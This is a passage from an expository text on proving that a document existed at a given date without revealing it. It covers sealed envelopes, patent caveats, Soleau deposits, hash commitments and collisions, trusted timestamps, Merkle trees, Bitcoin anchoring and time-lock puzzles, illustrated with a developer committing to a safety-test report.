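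It is also doubtful that hiding the French result from Germany achieved much, because Heisenberg had reached the same conclusion independently. Fermi wanted to publish the carbon measurement made in New York and lost his temper when Szilard objected, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to keep it secret. German scientists then made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and spent the war short of heavy water. Weart thinks that publishing the figure might have changed the course of the war. Publishing that one number would probably have added more danger than publishing the whole French reactor idea, but nobody could have told this by looking at two sealed envelopes.

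A paper deposit also stays secret only as long as the building is safe. German troops entered Paris in June 1940 and stayed for four years. If the letter remained in the Academy's archives during that time, its secrecy depended on the occupiers not knowing or not caring about it. Members of the team had escaped to England and went on working in Cambridge. Enerzine, a French trade publication, describes an October 1941 paper that lists the components of a nuclear reactor and ended up with the Royal Society in London. The Society's archivist said the wartime papers came to light only when staff catalogued the archives many years later.

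### What the Academy can vouch for

The Academy is well placed to certify the date of a deposit. It has no obvious interest in who wins most priority disputes, it numbers the envelopes in order, and it has been doing this for almost three centuries. Binding depends on the seal and the staff. Nobody records anything about the contents when an envelope arrives, so if an archivist helped an author swap the pages and reseal the envelope, the receipt and the register would still match. The 2004 rules do not mention publishing the register, so an outsider who wants to know how many envelopes an author has deposited must ask the Academy and trust its answer.

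A custodian can also lose an envelope. IESF, a French engineers' organisation that runs a similar service, states in its rules that it accepts no responsibility for lost or destroyed envelopes (IESF, 2021). An author whose envelope is lost or destroyed still has a dated, numbered receipt, but cannot prove what the envelope contained. Keeping a second copy at home does not help, because nobody can check that it is the same document.

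The largest gap is that nobody reviews the contents at deposit. The Académie des sciences words its rules carefully, referring to the discoveries that the envelopes "are supposed to contain". Depositors have occasionally sent objects instead of papers, and the archives still hold a sealed flask from 1760 with unidentified contents.

The Academy received sealed envelopes on N rays that had genuine seals and reliable dates, but the rays did not exist. The physicist René Blondlot, who was sincere but mistaken, announced them in 1903 as a new kind of radiation, which he detected by watching a screen glow very faintly in the dark. An American physicist, Robert Wood, visited his laboratory and quietly removed a prism that the apparatus needed to work, but Blondlot's assistant went on seeing the rays. When Wood put the prism back, the assistant thought he was taking it away and stopped seeing them.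 Wood's account appeared in September 1904 and ended most of the interest in N rays. Blondlot had presented fourteen notes on them to the Academy in 1903 and 1904, and for four of these he had deposited an envelope with a very similar title some weeks or months earlier. Other researchers were still depositing envelopes on N rays at the start of 1905.

A sealed envelope may describe a correct idea but omit the hardest part of making it work. In 1901 Charles Bertolus, from Saint-Étienne, proposed in his envelope that light-bulb filaments be made from metals such as tungsten, which can get much hotter than carbon and so give more light. He was right, and tungsten bulbs lit homes for most of the following century. But tungsten is stiff and brittle, and he did not explain how to make it into a thin wire. A Hungarian company found a way and patented its lamp in 1903. The Academy opened Bertolus's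 envelope in 2010.

The author's control over the opening makes an envelope less useful to anyone else. This rarely matters in priority disputes, because the person who needs the evidence is the one who can ask for it. But if Larkfield deposited its waterworks report, only Larkfield could ask the Academy to open it, and only after two years. Larkfield could also withdraw the envelope at any time. A regulator who asked about it later would learn when the envelope arrived and left, but would have to ask Larkfield what had been inside.

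## Patent caveats, Soleau envelopes and secret patents

Patent offices have also kept confidential descriptions of inventions, and some of these deposits have legal effects that an envelope at the French Academy lacks. From 1836 to 1910, an American inventor could file a secret notice, called a caveat, which obliged the Patent Office to warn him if someone else tried to patent the same invention. In France, a dated deposit called a Soleau envelope can help its owner keep using an invention that another person later patents. Governments have also kept whole patents secret because the inventions had military uses.

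### The American caveat

The U.S. Congress created the caveat in the *Patent Act of 1836* for inventors who wanted "further time to mature" an invention before applying for a patent. The inventor paid $20 and filed a description of the invention's purpose and distinguishing features with the Patent Office, which kept it in its confidential archives. If he later took out a patent, the $20 counted towards the $30 application fee.

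Suppose an inventor files a caveat for a new loom in March, and in October a rival applies to patent a similar one. The Commissioner of Patents puts the rival's application in the confidential archives, where the caveat is already kept, and writes to the first inventor, who has three months to file a full description with drawings and a model. If the Commissioner thinks the two claims conflict, his office decides who invented the loom first. If nobody else applies within a year of the caveat, the inventor must renew the caveat to stay protected.

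A caveat gave its owner a warning and a chance to compete for the patent, but it did not guarantee that he would win it. An American court held under the 1836 law that an inventor did not lose any rights by failing to file one. An old caveat could still be useful as evidence. In one dispute, the Patent Office accepted as testimony a caveat that had been in its archives since 1848.

The *Patent Act of 1870* set the fee at $10 and changed when the three months began. They had previously run from the day the inventor received the warning, but now ran from the day the office mailed it in Washington, plus the usual delivery time, which the office wrote on the notice. Presumably this stopped inventors from gaining time by claiming that the letter had arrived late.

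Somebody at the office had to know what the caveats contained in order to notice a conflict. That official did not have to judge whether the inventions worked, but he could leak or steal them. An archivist holding a sealed envelope would have to break the seal to do the same. Congress tried to reduce the risk in the 1870 law, which required all staff to swear an oath and the Commissioner and chief clerk to put up bonds of $10,000 and $5,000. It also barred every employee from acquiring an interest in a patent except by inheritance.

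The U.S. Congress (1910) abolished caveats from 1 July of that year, but left those already filed in force.

### Meucci, Bell and Gray

According to a U.S. House of Representatives resolution reproduced by the History News Network, Antonio Meucci, an Italian inventor living in New York, filed a caveat on 28 December 1871 because he could not afford a full patent application. He could not renew the caveat after 1874, and Alexander Graham Bell received a patent for the telephone in March 1876. The House declared that if Meucci had been able to pay the $10 fee, "no patent could have been issued to Bell".

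The 1870 law does not support that conclusion. If Meucci's caveat lapsed in December 1874, he would have needed two more renewals, costing $20 in total, to keep it in force when Bell applied in February 1876. The Patent Office would then have written to him and given him about three months to file the full application that he had been unable to afford in 1871. He would still have had to persuade an examiner that he had invented the same thing before Bell.

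Meucci made that argument later, as a defendant in *American Bell Telephone Co. v. Globe Telephone Co. and others*. He testified that he had perfected a "speaking telegraph" in 1871, but the court ruled for Bell's company. The federal government separately sued to annul Bell's patent for fraud. That case ended without a decision on who had invented the telephone, because by then Meucci was dead and the patent had expired. The caveat's date and lapse are documented, but people still disagree about whether Meucci had a working electrical telephone when he filed it.

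On 14 February 1876, Bell's lawyers filed his patent application, and Elisha Gray's lawyers filed a caveat for a device that would also transmit speech. Historians disagree about which document arrived first. The order mattered because Gray was legally entitled to a warning only about applications filed within the year after his caveat, and Bell's may have arrived a few hours before it.

Some of Bell's competitors made the more serious allegation that Bell had dishonestly learned what was in Gray's caveat, and that somebody had then written matter from it into Bell's application. Bell's counsel told the U.S. Supreme Court that two rival companies were alleging three forgeries in the Patent Office's files. The Court upheld Bell's patents on 19 March 1888, in *Dolbear v. American Bell Telephone Company* and the cases heard with it. If the allegation had been true, the office would have failed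 at both hiding and binding, because the contents of Gray's caveat would have leaked and Bell's application would have been changed after he filed it.

### The Soleau envelope

The Soleau envelope is a dated deposit with INPI, the French patent office. The Quebec language office (OQLF) describes the paper form in its dictionary entry *enveloppe soleau*. The inventor puts a copy of a description in each of the envelope's two compartments. INPI registers and keeps one copy, and returns the other with a serial number and the date. If INPI loses its copy, the depositor still has the description itself and not only a receipt, although a court might ask whether he had tampered with it.

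*Protecting and managing intellectual property* (Sasiuk and Cayssol, 2022) gives the paper envelope's limit as seven A4 sheets, too few for Larkfield's forty-page report. INPI's *Chiffres-clés de la propriété industrielle* (2017) counts 36,731 Soleau deposits in 2016, compared with about fifty a year at the Academy. Only 245 used the electronic version, which INPI launched that December.

INPI's *Déposer une enveloppe eSoleau* (2025) describes two ways to make an electronic deposit. In the first, the depositor uploads up to 100 files, totalling no more than 2 gigabytes, and INPI stores them. In the second, the depositor's browser computes a hash of each file and sends INPI only the hashes. INPI then cannot read or leak the files, but the depositor must keep them, because the hashes are useless as proof without the unchanged originals.

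A deposit lasts five years, and its owner can extend it by five years at a time up to a total of twenty. The first 50 megabytes cost €15, and each further 50 megabytes costs €10. Each extension costs the same as the original deposit. Larkfield could store a 40-megabyte report for the full twenty years for €60, or a 120-megabyte one, with its transcripts, for €140. When the period ends, INPI deletes the deposit and can no longer return it. The Academy kept Wolfgang Doeblin's mathematics for sixty years, forty years longer than INPI would have.

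INPI's software checks the files for viruses and rejects empty ones, but a depositor can still submit a file full of random letters. He receives a secret code that lets him retrieve his files, transfer the deposit to somebody else, or have INPI destroy it. A regulator investigating Larkfield would face the same problem as with the Academy's envelopes, because the company could withdraw the evidence.

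### What the envelope proves in a French court

Suppose a workshop in Lyon finds a better way to harden glass, makes a Soleau deposit in March, and keeps the method secret. In June a competitor who independently found the same method applies for a patent, and later sues the workshop for infringing it. Under French law, a person who already possessed the invention in good faith on French territory when someone else applied to patent it may keep using it despite the patent. The workshop can use its envelope to show that it had the method in March. French courts developed the rule protecting prior possessors in the years after the patent law of 1844, and the legislature wrote it into statute in 1968.

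The envelope shows only what the description contains, so a vague description may not be enough. *Contrefaçon et possession personnelle antérieure* (2024), a guide from the French medical society SFORL, explains that a person claiming the right of prior personal possession must generally show at least intellectual knowledge of the invention. Courts have disagreed about whether the person must also have put the invention into practice.

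Even if the workshop wins, it gains only the right to continue using the method. It cannot stop others from using it, and the competitor's patent remains enforceable against everyone else. The workshop can transfer its right only together with the business, or the part of the business, that the right belongs to. INPI warns in *Protéger ses créations* that the envelope is not an industrial property title.

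### i-DEPOT and WIPO PROOF

The Benelux Office for Intellectual Property, which serves Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, runs an online service called the i-DEPOT. Like the Soleau envelope, it provides evidence of a date but does not grant a patent.

The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, ran a service called WIPO PROOF from May 2020. Customers received a token containing a hash of their file and the time at which WIPO had stamped it. In October 2021 WIPO's member states decided to close the service. WIPO cited the rapid evolution of the market and "a re-evaluation of the business case". Managing IP's *WIPO Proof to end in 2022 after poor demand* attributes the closure to low demand and reports that WIPO's director general thought the organisation should not compete with private companies.

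WIPO stopped issuing tokens on 31 January 2022, but it says that anyone with the original file, its token and WIPO's published certificates can still check the date with free software. WIPO will store tokens only until 31 January 2027, according to *Digital Intellectual Assets*, a page from Singapore's intellectual property office (IPOS). A customer who has no copy of the token by then will have no evidence of the file's date.

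State services can close too. The French economy ministry's *Arrêté du 8 juillet 2026* repealed the rules for another kind of double envelope at INPI, which employees had used to declare inventions to their employers. The old rules still apply to envelopes already deposited, much as Congress did not change existing caveats in 1910. A developer who needs evidence to last for decades should probably choose a form, such as WIPO's tokens, that others can check without the office's help.

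### Patents that the state kept secret

An inventor normally gets a patent in exchange for publishing the invention, which is unsuitable when the description would help an enemy. Leo Szilard faced this problem with his patent on nuclear chain reactions, before he tried in 1939 to stop Joliot's team from publishing its work on fission. He assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, which kept it secret. The specification was published only years later.

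Szilard thought of the chain reaction before anyone had identified fission. An examiner could compare his application with earlier patents and check that it was clear, but could not confirm that a chain reaction was possible, because nobody yet knew of a nuclear reaction that would sustain one. The Admiralty therefore kept the idea secret without knowing whether it would work. The secrecy was evidence that Szilard had persuaded some officials to take the danger seriously, and later physics showed that he was right.

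Other countries have had to adapt their patent procedures to keep inventions secret. In the United States, applicants who stopped pursuing an application normally lost it as abandoned. A 1939 version of the law, in a document released by the NSA, exempted government-owned applications if the head of a government department certified within three years that the invention was important to national defence. Shortly before a three-year period ended, the Commissioner of Patents had to write to the department. The letter gave officials an occasion to ask whether the secrecy was still worthwhile, which nobody has to do for an envelope at the Academy.

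In France today, an applicant whose invention may matter to national defence fills in the usual online form but posts or hand-delivers the description and drawings on paper instead of uploading them. INPI asks for these papers in an inner envelope, with two copies of a notice to the defence authorities on top, so that whoever opens the outer envelope will see them. INPI returns one copy as a receipt.

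### What an examiner adds

*Senate Report No. 82-1979* recounts that from 1793 the U.S. government granted a patent, without examination, to anyone who filed the right papers and paid the fees. A patent of that period was evidence of a date and a claim, much like a Soleau envelope, although it also gave its owner an exclusive right. Dissatisfaction with this system led to the 1836 law, which required officials to check whether anyone had already invented, patented or published the invention, and whether the description was adequate.

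The same law required a description clear enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention. Applicants also had to supply a model where possible or, for a new substance, enough of the substance and its ingredients for experiments. An official could therefore often tell whether a machine described on paper matched its model, though the law did not require him to run the model.

An examination like this would be useful to Larkfield, even though a failed safety test is not a patentable invention. An examiner looking for earlier publications might find that the model's method was already in the control system's manual. The examiner might also find that the report left out a step, so nobody could repeat the test from it. An archivist dating an unopened envelope or an astronomer counting the letters in an anagram could not discover either problem.

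However, requiring a full description makes the deposit more dangerous for the custodian to hold. If a competent examiner can reproduce an attack from a report, so can a thief who steals it, whereas a vague report may give the thief nothing that works. People outside the office still have to trust the examiner's account of what he read, and if the deposit itself is secret, as Szilard's patent was, they may not know it exists.

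## Hash commitments and trusted timestamps

A hash commitment lets a developer fix the content of a report without giving the report to anyone. The developer publishes the report's hash and keeps the file. INPI's hash-only deposits and WIPO's tokens use the same idea, though both rely on an office for the date.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 always gives 256 bits, which programs usually display as 64 characters. In an example by the Bitcoin developer Todd, the hash of a file containing only the line "Hello World!" begins 03ba204e. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same value, and changing one character gives an unrelated value.

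There are far more possible files than possible hashes, so some files must share a hash, just as many Latin sentences share the same letters. A good hash function makes those files impossible to find in practice. Cryptographers ask for three kinds of resistance:

- Preimage resistance: given only a hash, nobody can feasibly find a file that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash.
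- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash, even when free to choose both.

### The commitment and its opening

To commit to a report *m*, Larkfield picks a long random value *r*, the nonce, and publishes

*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the nonce and the report form one file, with the nonce first. To open the commitment, Larkfield releases *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *c*.

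Everybody has to agree on the length of the nonce beforehand. Otherwise Larkfield could later claim that the first page of the report was part of the nonce, which would shorten the report without changing the combined file or its hash.

Binding requires collision resistance. Without it, Larkfield could write one report with 9 successes and another with 1 before publishing anything, and adjust both until their hashes matched. Second-preimage resistance would be enough to stop a thief from substituting another report for the one he stole, because he would have to match a hash he did not choose, but Larkfield chooses both documents. Haber and Stornetta similarly pointed out that people who sign a document have an interest in following the instructions, while a dishonest user of timestamps might deliberately pick a hash function with easy collisions. Larkfield should therefore use a public standard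 rather than a function of its own design.

Hiding depends on the nonce as well as the function. Preimage resistance alone doesn't guarantee hiding, because a function could be hard to reverse and still leak part of its input. Designers also assume that the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know *r*. If that assumption holds and the nonce is much longer than the hash (for example, 512 bits and 256 bits), almost every possible report has some nonce that would produce *c*, so even unlimited computing power could not single out the real one.

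### Guessing and collisions in numbers

Suppose Larkfield leaves out the nonce and hashes one sentence naming a waterworks, a score out of 20 and the method the model used. A rival who guesses the wording and lists 2,000 waterworks, 21 possible scores and 24 methods has 2,000 × 21 × 24 = 1,008,000 sentences to try. At ten million hashes a second, the rival finds the right one within about a tenth of a second. Preimage resistance doesn't help, because the rival hashes guesses and never has to reverse the function. With a secret 256-bit nonce, the rival would have to try each sentence with about 10⁷⁷ different nonces.

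A forty-page report is much harder to guess than a sentence, but it still needs a secret nonce. Without one, anyone with a leaked copy could hash it and confirm from the published value that it was genuine.

Finding a collision takes far less work than reversing a hash, because the committer can compare many versions of one report with many versions of another. Suppose the function gives *n* bits, so any two files match with probability 1 in 2ⁿ. If Larkfield prepares 2^(*n*/2) versions of the alarming report and as many of the reassuring one, it has 2ⁿ pairs to compare and can expect about one match. It can make that many versions of each report without changing the wording, by choosing between one space and two at each of *n*/2 places in the text.

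An *n*-bit hash gives at most about *n*/2 bits of collision resistance. For SHA3-224, a standard function with a 224-bit output, that limit is 112 bits, which means finding a collision would take about 5 × 10³³ hashes. A machine that computed a billion billion hashes a second would need roughly 165 million years to find one. For a 128-bit hash, it would need only about 18 seconds, even if the function had no flaws.

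### Twelve election predictions with one hash

In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and her co-authors showed how to find collisions in MD5, a 128-bit hash function. The colliding files looked like random characters, so many practitioners thought the discovery hardly mattered.

On 30 November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the next American president. They said they would keep the prediction secret to avoid influencing voters, and they published its MD5 hash. Further down the page, they revealed that they had made twelve PDF files, each naming a different winner, all with the same hash. They showed ten, including files for Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton, and kept two hidden. After the election, they could have published only the correct file.

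MD5 reads a file in blocks and updates an internal state after each one. If two files reach the same state and are identical from then on, they have the same hash. The team put a hidden image in each PDF and used its random-looking data to bring pairs of files to the same state. It then merged the pairs with each other, as in a knockout tournament, so twelve files needed eleven merges. The team had stopped at eight files, but when it heard that Al Gore had won the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, it added four more, including one that named him.

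Each merge took less than two days on one PlayStation and an ordinary PC, so all eleven would have taken about three weeks at most. An earlier version of the method had needed thousands of PCs for months. Someone who examined a single file, even bit by bit, would have found only one candidate's name. An accurate timestamp would not have exposed the trick either, since the hash did exist in November 2007.

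Haber and Stornetta suggested in 1991 that fixing a document's format would make useful collisions harder to find, because very few strings are acceptable English. The hidden image avoided this constraint, because image data doesn't have to read like English. Larkfield's commitment would be more convincing if it covered plain text. A long nonce at the end of the document could hide the same kind of data as the image did, which is a good reason to put a fixed-length nonce at the beginning.

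Stevens and colleagues expected SHA-1, the 160-bit function that many people used instead of MD5, to fail eventually too. A team that included Stevens published a SHA-1 collision in 2017.

### Writing the prediction after the event

The election team had to choose its twelve names in advance. *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2005) described a way to write the prediction after the event. The attack works against hash functions that, like MD5, carry forward a state no longer than the final hash.

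1. Before publishing anything, the cheat builds a much larger knockout tournament, with about 2⁴¹ starting states that all lead to one hash.
2. He publishes the hash and waits.
3. After the event, he writes an accurate account of it, then tries random-looking endings until one brings the file to any of the 2⁴¹ starting states. For a 128-bit hash this takes about 2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁴¹ = 2⁸⁷ trials.
4. He adds the data that leads from that state to the published hash.

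In an example from Kelsey and Kohno's slides, Nostradamus prints an MD5 hash in a newspaper in January 2006. A year later he reveals a file with the correct closing prices for the S&P 500 shares, followed by rambling predictions. The rambling would presumably help disguise the end of the file.

According to the slides, attacking any 128-bit hash of this design would take 2⁸⁷ hash computations, even if the hash had no flaws. A machine computing a billion billion hashes per second would need about five years. For a 256-bit hash, the same calculation gives about 2¹⁷² computations, which is far out of reach.

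In 1992, Bayer and colleagues assumed that nobody could extend a fragment into a document with a given hash unless they knew the fragment before the hash existed. The herding attack breaks this assumption, but it requires finding many collisions, so a collision-resistant hash function is still safe from it.

### Linked timestamps

A hash does not show when it was computed. Larkfield's file would give the same hash in August as in March, so evidence of the date has to come from outside the file.

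A time-stamping service can add the date to a hash and sign the result, but a dishonest service could sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta proposed linking these signed certificates to make this difficult.

Suppose Larkfield makes the five-hundredth request. The service signs a certificate

C₅₀₀ = (500, *t*₅₀₀, *id*₅₀₀, *c*, L₅₀₀)

which gives the request number, the time, Larkfield's client number, its hash and some linking information. That information comes from the request before:

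L₅₀₀ = (*t*₄₉₉, *id*₄₉₉, *y*₄₉₉, H(L₄₉₉))

Here *y*₄₉₉ is the hash that the previous client submitted. When the next request arrives, the service tells Larkfield which client made it. If a regulator later suspects that Larkfield and the service conspired, she can ask client 501 for its certificate, which should contain Larkfield's hash. She can then ask client 502, or go back to client 499, and continue for as long as she likes.

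The service could back-date Larkfield's hash only by fitting it into certificates that other clients already hold, and could post-date it only if it had hashes that clients have not yet submitted. The only other way to cheat is to fabricate a chain of certificates so long that the regulator gives up before reaching the end.

Nobody has to trust the service about the date, but some of the other clients must be honest and keep their certificates. Haber and Stornetta also described a version that links each request to several neighbours, so that one client's lost certificate doesn't break the chain. The date is only as precise as the gap between neighbouring requests, so a service can place a document within a couple of minutes if it receives one request a minute, but only within about two weeks if it receives one a week.

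Their other scheme replaces the service with witnesses. A public formula uses the document's hash to pick *k* clients, apparently at random, and each of them signs the hash and the time. If half of all clients are corrupt and *k* is 100, a cheat would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ hashes before the formula picked only corrupt clients. Haber and Stornetta noted that he would also need a plausible document for whichever hash worked. With a nonce, however, he can keep the same document and change only *r*, so *k* has to be large enough to make the search impractical on its own.

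### A time-stamping authority

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually called RFC 3161, sets out a simpler standard that relies on a trusted authority. A client sends the authority a hash. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs all three, and returns the result as a token. The authority never receives the document, and the token does not name the client.

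A timestamp token may state how accurate its time is. If two tokens are each accurate to within one second and their times differ by 1.5 seconds, nobody can be sure which came first unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens. Todd's *Disposable Key Trusted Timestamping Design* (2017) judged that a trusted authority could credibly offer precision of about a second.

Users have to trust the authority because it can sign a token with any date, as can anyone who steals its signing key. After a theft, nobody can trust even the honest tokens signed with that key unless other evidence distinguishes them from forgeries. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a log of every token it issues, or that clients get tokens from two authorities. Todd proposed that the authority use a different key for each short period and delete it afterwards, so that a later thief could not back-date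 anything.

Two tokens for the same file contain the same hash, so anyone who sees both can tell that they probably refer to the same document. If Larkfield wants to stamp its report twice without revealing that the tokens are related, it needs a new nonce for the second commitment.

### One hash for eight reports

A developer with several reports can arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree to commit to all of them with one short value and later open just one.

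Suppose Larkfield has eight reports. It gives each report its own nonce and computes eight commitments, *h*₁ to *h*₈, where *h*₁ = H(*r*₁ ‖ *m*₁) and so on. It hashes neighbouring pairs together to get *h*₁₂, *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈, then hashes those in pairs to get *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈. It hashes these two together to get the root, which is the only value it publishes.

In September, Larkfield wants to open the third report. It releases *r*₃, *m*₃ and three sibling hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. A journalist computes

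*h*₃ = H(*r*₃ ‖ *m*₃)

*h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)

*h*₁₂₃₄ = H(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)

root = H(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈)

and checks that the last value matches the published root. The three siblings stand in for one, two and four reports, which account for all seven that stay secret. Larkfield must also say whether each sibling goes on the left or the right, because reversing the order changes the hash.

The other reports stay secret only if each has its own nonce. Otherwise, the journalist could test guesses about the fourth report against *h*₄. With separate nonces, she can use the sibling hashes only to check the root.

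Bayer and colleagues give the number of siblings as log₂ *N*, rounded up, for *N* documents, so proving that one document is in a tree of a million takes only 20. But the journalist can't tell from those siblings what the unopened reports contain, or whether Larkfield opened the third because it was the only one that came true.

### Newspapers and Bitcoin

A time-stamping service can use the same kind of tree to combine many clients' hashes and publish the root where it cannot secretly edit it. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) describes how the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, publishing in the New York Times. At regular intervals, the service builds a tree from the latest requests, hashes the root together with the previous published value, and publishes the result. Each client keeps the sibling hashes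 for its own document, so a sceptic can check them against an old newspaper in a library.

Clients have to trust Surety to accept their requests and the newspaper to print the same value in every copy, but they don't have to trust Surety about the date. The newspaper shows only that the hash existed before that issue went to press. If the service publishes once a week, a client who submits a hash just after one notice appears has to wait a week for a date that doesn't depend on trusting Surety.

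Todd's OpenTimestamps uses Bitcoin instead of a newspaper. Bitcoin's public ledger is a chain of blocks, each containing the hash of the one before. Computers called miners compete to add blocks by doing huge amounts of computation. To alter an old block, someone would have to redo the computation for it and every later block faster than the other miners add new ones.

OpenTimestamps hashes a file on the user's computer, so the file never leaves the machine. A server combines the hash with those of other users in a tree and puts the root into one Bitcoin transaction. According to the project's *A timestamping proof standard*, its servers are free and require no registration. Bitcoin arranges the transactions in each block in another Merkle tree, and the block's header contains that tree's root and a time. The user receives the sibling hashes needed to compute the block's root from the file.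 For Todd's "Hello World!" file, eleven sibling hashes connect the transaction to the root of a block dated 28 May 2015, which is enough for a block with up to 2,048 transactions.

Users don't have to trust the servers, because a server can't forge the block that gives the date. A server can go offline before the user has a complete proof, so the software sends each hash to two servers by default. Users must still trust that dishonest miners are in the minority. Todd estimates that a block's time is very likely right to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. That is much less precise than a timestamp from an honest authority, but it makes little difference if the dispute is over whether Larkfield wrote its report in March or August.

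Larkfield could use both methods. If it recorded the authority's signed token in the Bitcoin blockchain the same day, the theft of the authority's key the following year would not cast doubt on the token.

### Qualified time stamps in the European Union

European law favours "qualified" time stamps, which come from providers that official supervisors have approved. Article 41 of the regulation on electronic identification, in the text reproduced by Better Regulation, creates a presumption that the date and time on a qualified stamp are accurate and that nobody has altered the data. It also requires every member state to recognise qualified stamps issued in any other member state. The British version of the article, in *Trust Services*, keeps the presumption but omits the recognition rule.

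A court cannot reject another kind of electronic time stamp solely because it is electronic or unqualified. If Larkfield relied only on Bitcoin, it could still offer the proof as evidence, but it would get no presumption and might have to call an expert to explain Merkle trees to a judge. Sorge and Leicht (2022) compared blockchains with electronic time stamps and surmise that the two are to some extent interchangeable.

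*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) lists the technical standards for qualified timestamps. It calls for RFC 3161 over an encrypted web connection, signing keys inside certified hardware, and a penetration test at least once a year. The provider's hash functions must come from an agreed European list, which takes into account how long the timestamp must last. A provider may use other practices, but must then show its supervisor that they meet the law's requirements.

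### Renewing a commitment

If somebody breaks a hash function, every earlier timestamp that relied on it becomes doubtful. Haber and Stornetta proposed renewing each timestamp with a stronger function while the old one was still safe. In 1991 they thought stamping the old certificate again would be enough. The following year, Bayer and colleagues corrected this: the new stamp has to cover the document as well, because the old certificate contains only the old hash. If Larkfield later learned to find collisions, it could produce two reports that matched that hash, and a new stamp on the certificate alone would fit both.

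While a commitment is sealed, only the developer can renew it, because nobody else has the document. A regulator could stamp *c* again every year, but that would not fix the problem. A developer that plans to keep a result secret for decades would have to keep renewing its commitment throughout that time, and outsiders should be suspicious if it stops.

### What a valid opening proves

An opening that matches the commitment, together with a sound timestamp, proves that these exact bytes existed by that date. Larkfield therefore has to keep the original file, not just its wording. If an employee opens the report in September and saves it again, the program may change a date hidden inside the file, and the hash will no longer match. Larkfield also has to keep the nonce, because it can't open the commitment without it.

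The opening does not prove who wrote the file. An RFC 3161 token does not identify who requested it, so someone who stole a copy of Larkfield's report could timestamp it before Larkfield did. Larkfield could digitally sign the report and commit to the signed copy, which would show that someone with Larkfield's signing key had approved the text by the date of the timestamp.

A timestamp also doesn't prove that the content is true. Todd gives the example of a colleague who denies having said something in an online chat. A timestamp on the chat log is weak evidence, because somebody could have written two conflicting logs and stamped both, but they would have had to know at the time that the conversation would matter. Haber and Stornetta used similar reasoning to suggest that companies routinely stamp all their documents, before anyone can tell which will become incriminating or what an embarrassed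 employee would want to change. If Larkfield stamped the logs of every test each night, they would be hard to rewrite after an accident at a waterworks, but staff who wanted an alarming result on 3 March could still invent one on 2 March.

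## Time-lock puzzles, key escrow and dead-man switches

A hash or a timestamp does not force a developer to open its commitment. Larkfield could publish a hash of its report in March and refuse to release the report in September, saying it was still too dangerous. To give up that choice, it would have to publish the encrypted report and arrange for the key to become available without its help. The key could be the answer to a very long calculation, or a network could publish it on a fixed date. Larkfield could also split the key among several people, or arrange for somebody to release it if the company stops communicating.

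### Repeated squaring

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, looked for a way to "send information into the future", a problem they credit to Timothy May. Encrypting a message with a key short enough for a computer to guess in about the right time, then discarding the key, does not reliably control the delay. A thousand computers would guess a thousand times faster than one, and a lucky solver could find the key on the first day.

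They replaced guessing with a calculation that a solver has to do in order. Arithmetic modulo *n* keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*. The solver starts with a number such as 2, squares it, keeps the remainder, squares that, and carries on for *t* rounds. The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum that was supposed to be uncrackable* (2019) gives a small example with *n* = 11 × 23 = 253 and *t* = 10:

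2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71

The 3 is the remainder when 16², or 256, is divided by 253. Suppose the key to a file is the number 100. The puzzle's creator adds 71 to it and publishes the total, 171, along with *n* and *t*. Anyone who does the ten squarings gets 71 and can subtract it from 171 to recover the key.

The creator can reach 71 faster by using the factors of *n*. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Euler's theorem implies that 2 to the power (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 253, so the creator can subtract 220 from the exponent four times without changing the result. That leaves 2¹⁴⁴, which also gives 71 modulo 253. The shortcut makes little difference here, but in a real puzzle with a 2,048-bit *n*, the creator needs only about two thousand squarings instead of trillions.

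Anyone who can factor *n* can take the same shortcut, so an *n* used in practice has to be too large to factor. Everyone else has to do all the squarings, and extra computers hardly help because each squaring depends on the result of the one before. Rivest and colleagues knew of no obvious faster method, but they had not proved that one was impossible. They also allowed that computers might share some of the work within a single squaring.

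### A 35-year puzzle

MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science sealed a time capsule in April 1999 to mark its 35th anniversary. Ron Rivest set a puzzle, known as LCS35, that was supposed to keep the capsule shut for another 35 years.

Rivest (1999) wrote a short program to choose the number of squarings. He assumed that a computer could do 3,000 squarings a second in 1999, and that speeds would grow by about 22% a year until 2012 and 7.5% a year after that. He expected a solver to move to the fastest new machine every year. The program gave 79,685,186,856,218 squarings, which would have taken about 840 years at the 1999 speed.

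Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the LCS35 puzzle on 15 April 2019 using an ordinary PC processor and a free mathematics library. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) gives his running time as three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives three and a half years. If the shorter figure is right, he averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, compared with the rate of about 65,000 by 2017 implied by Rivest's growth rates. A second team used an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for one task, and finished on 10 May 2019 after two months.

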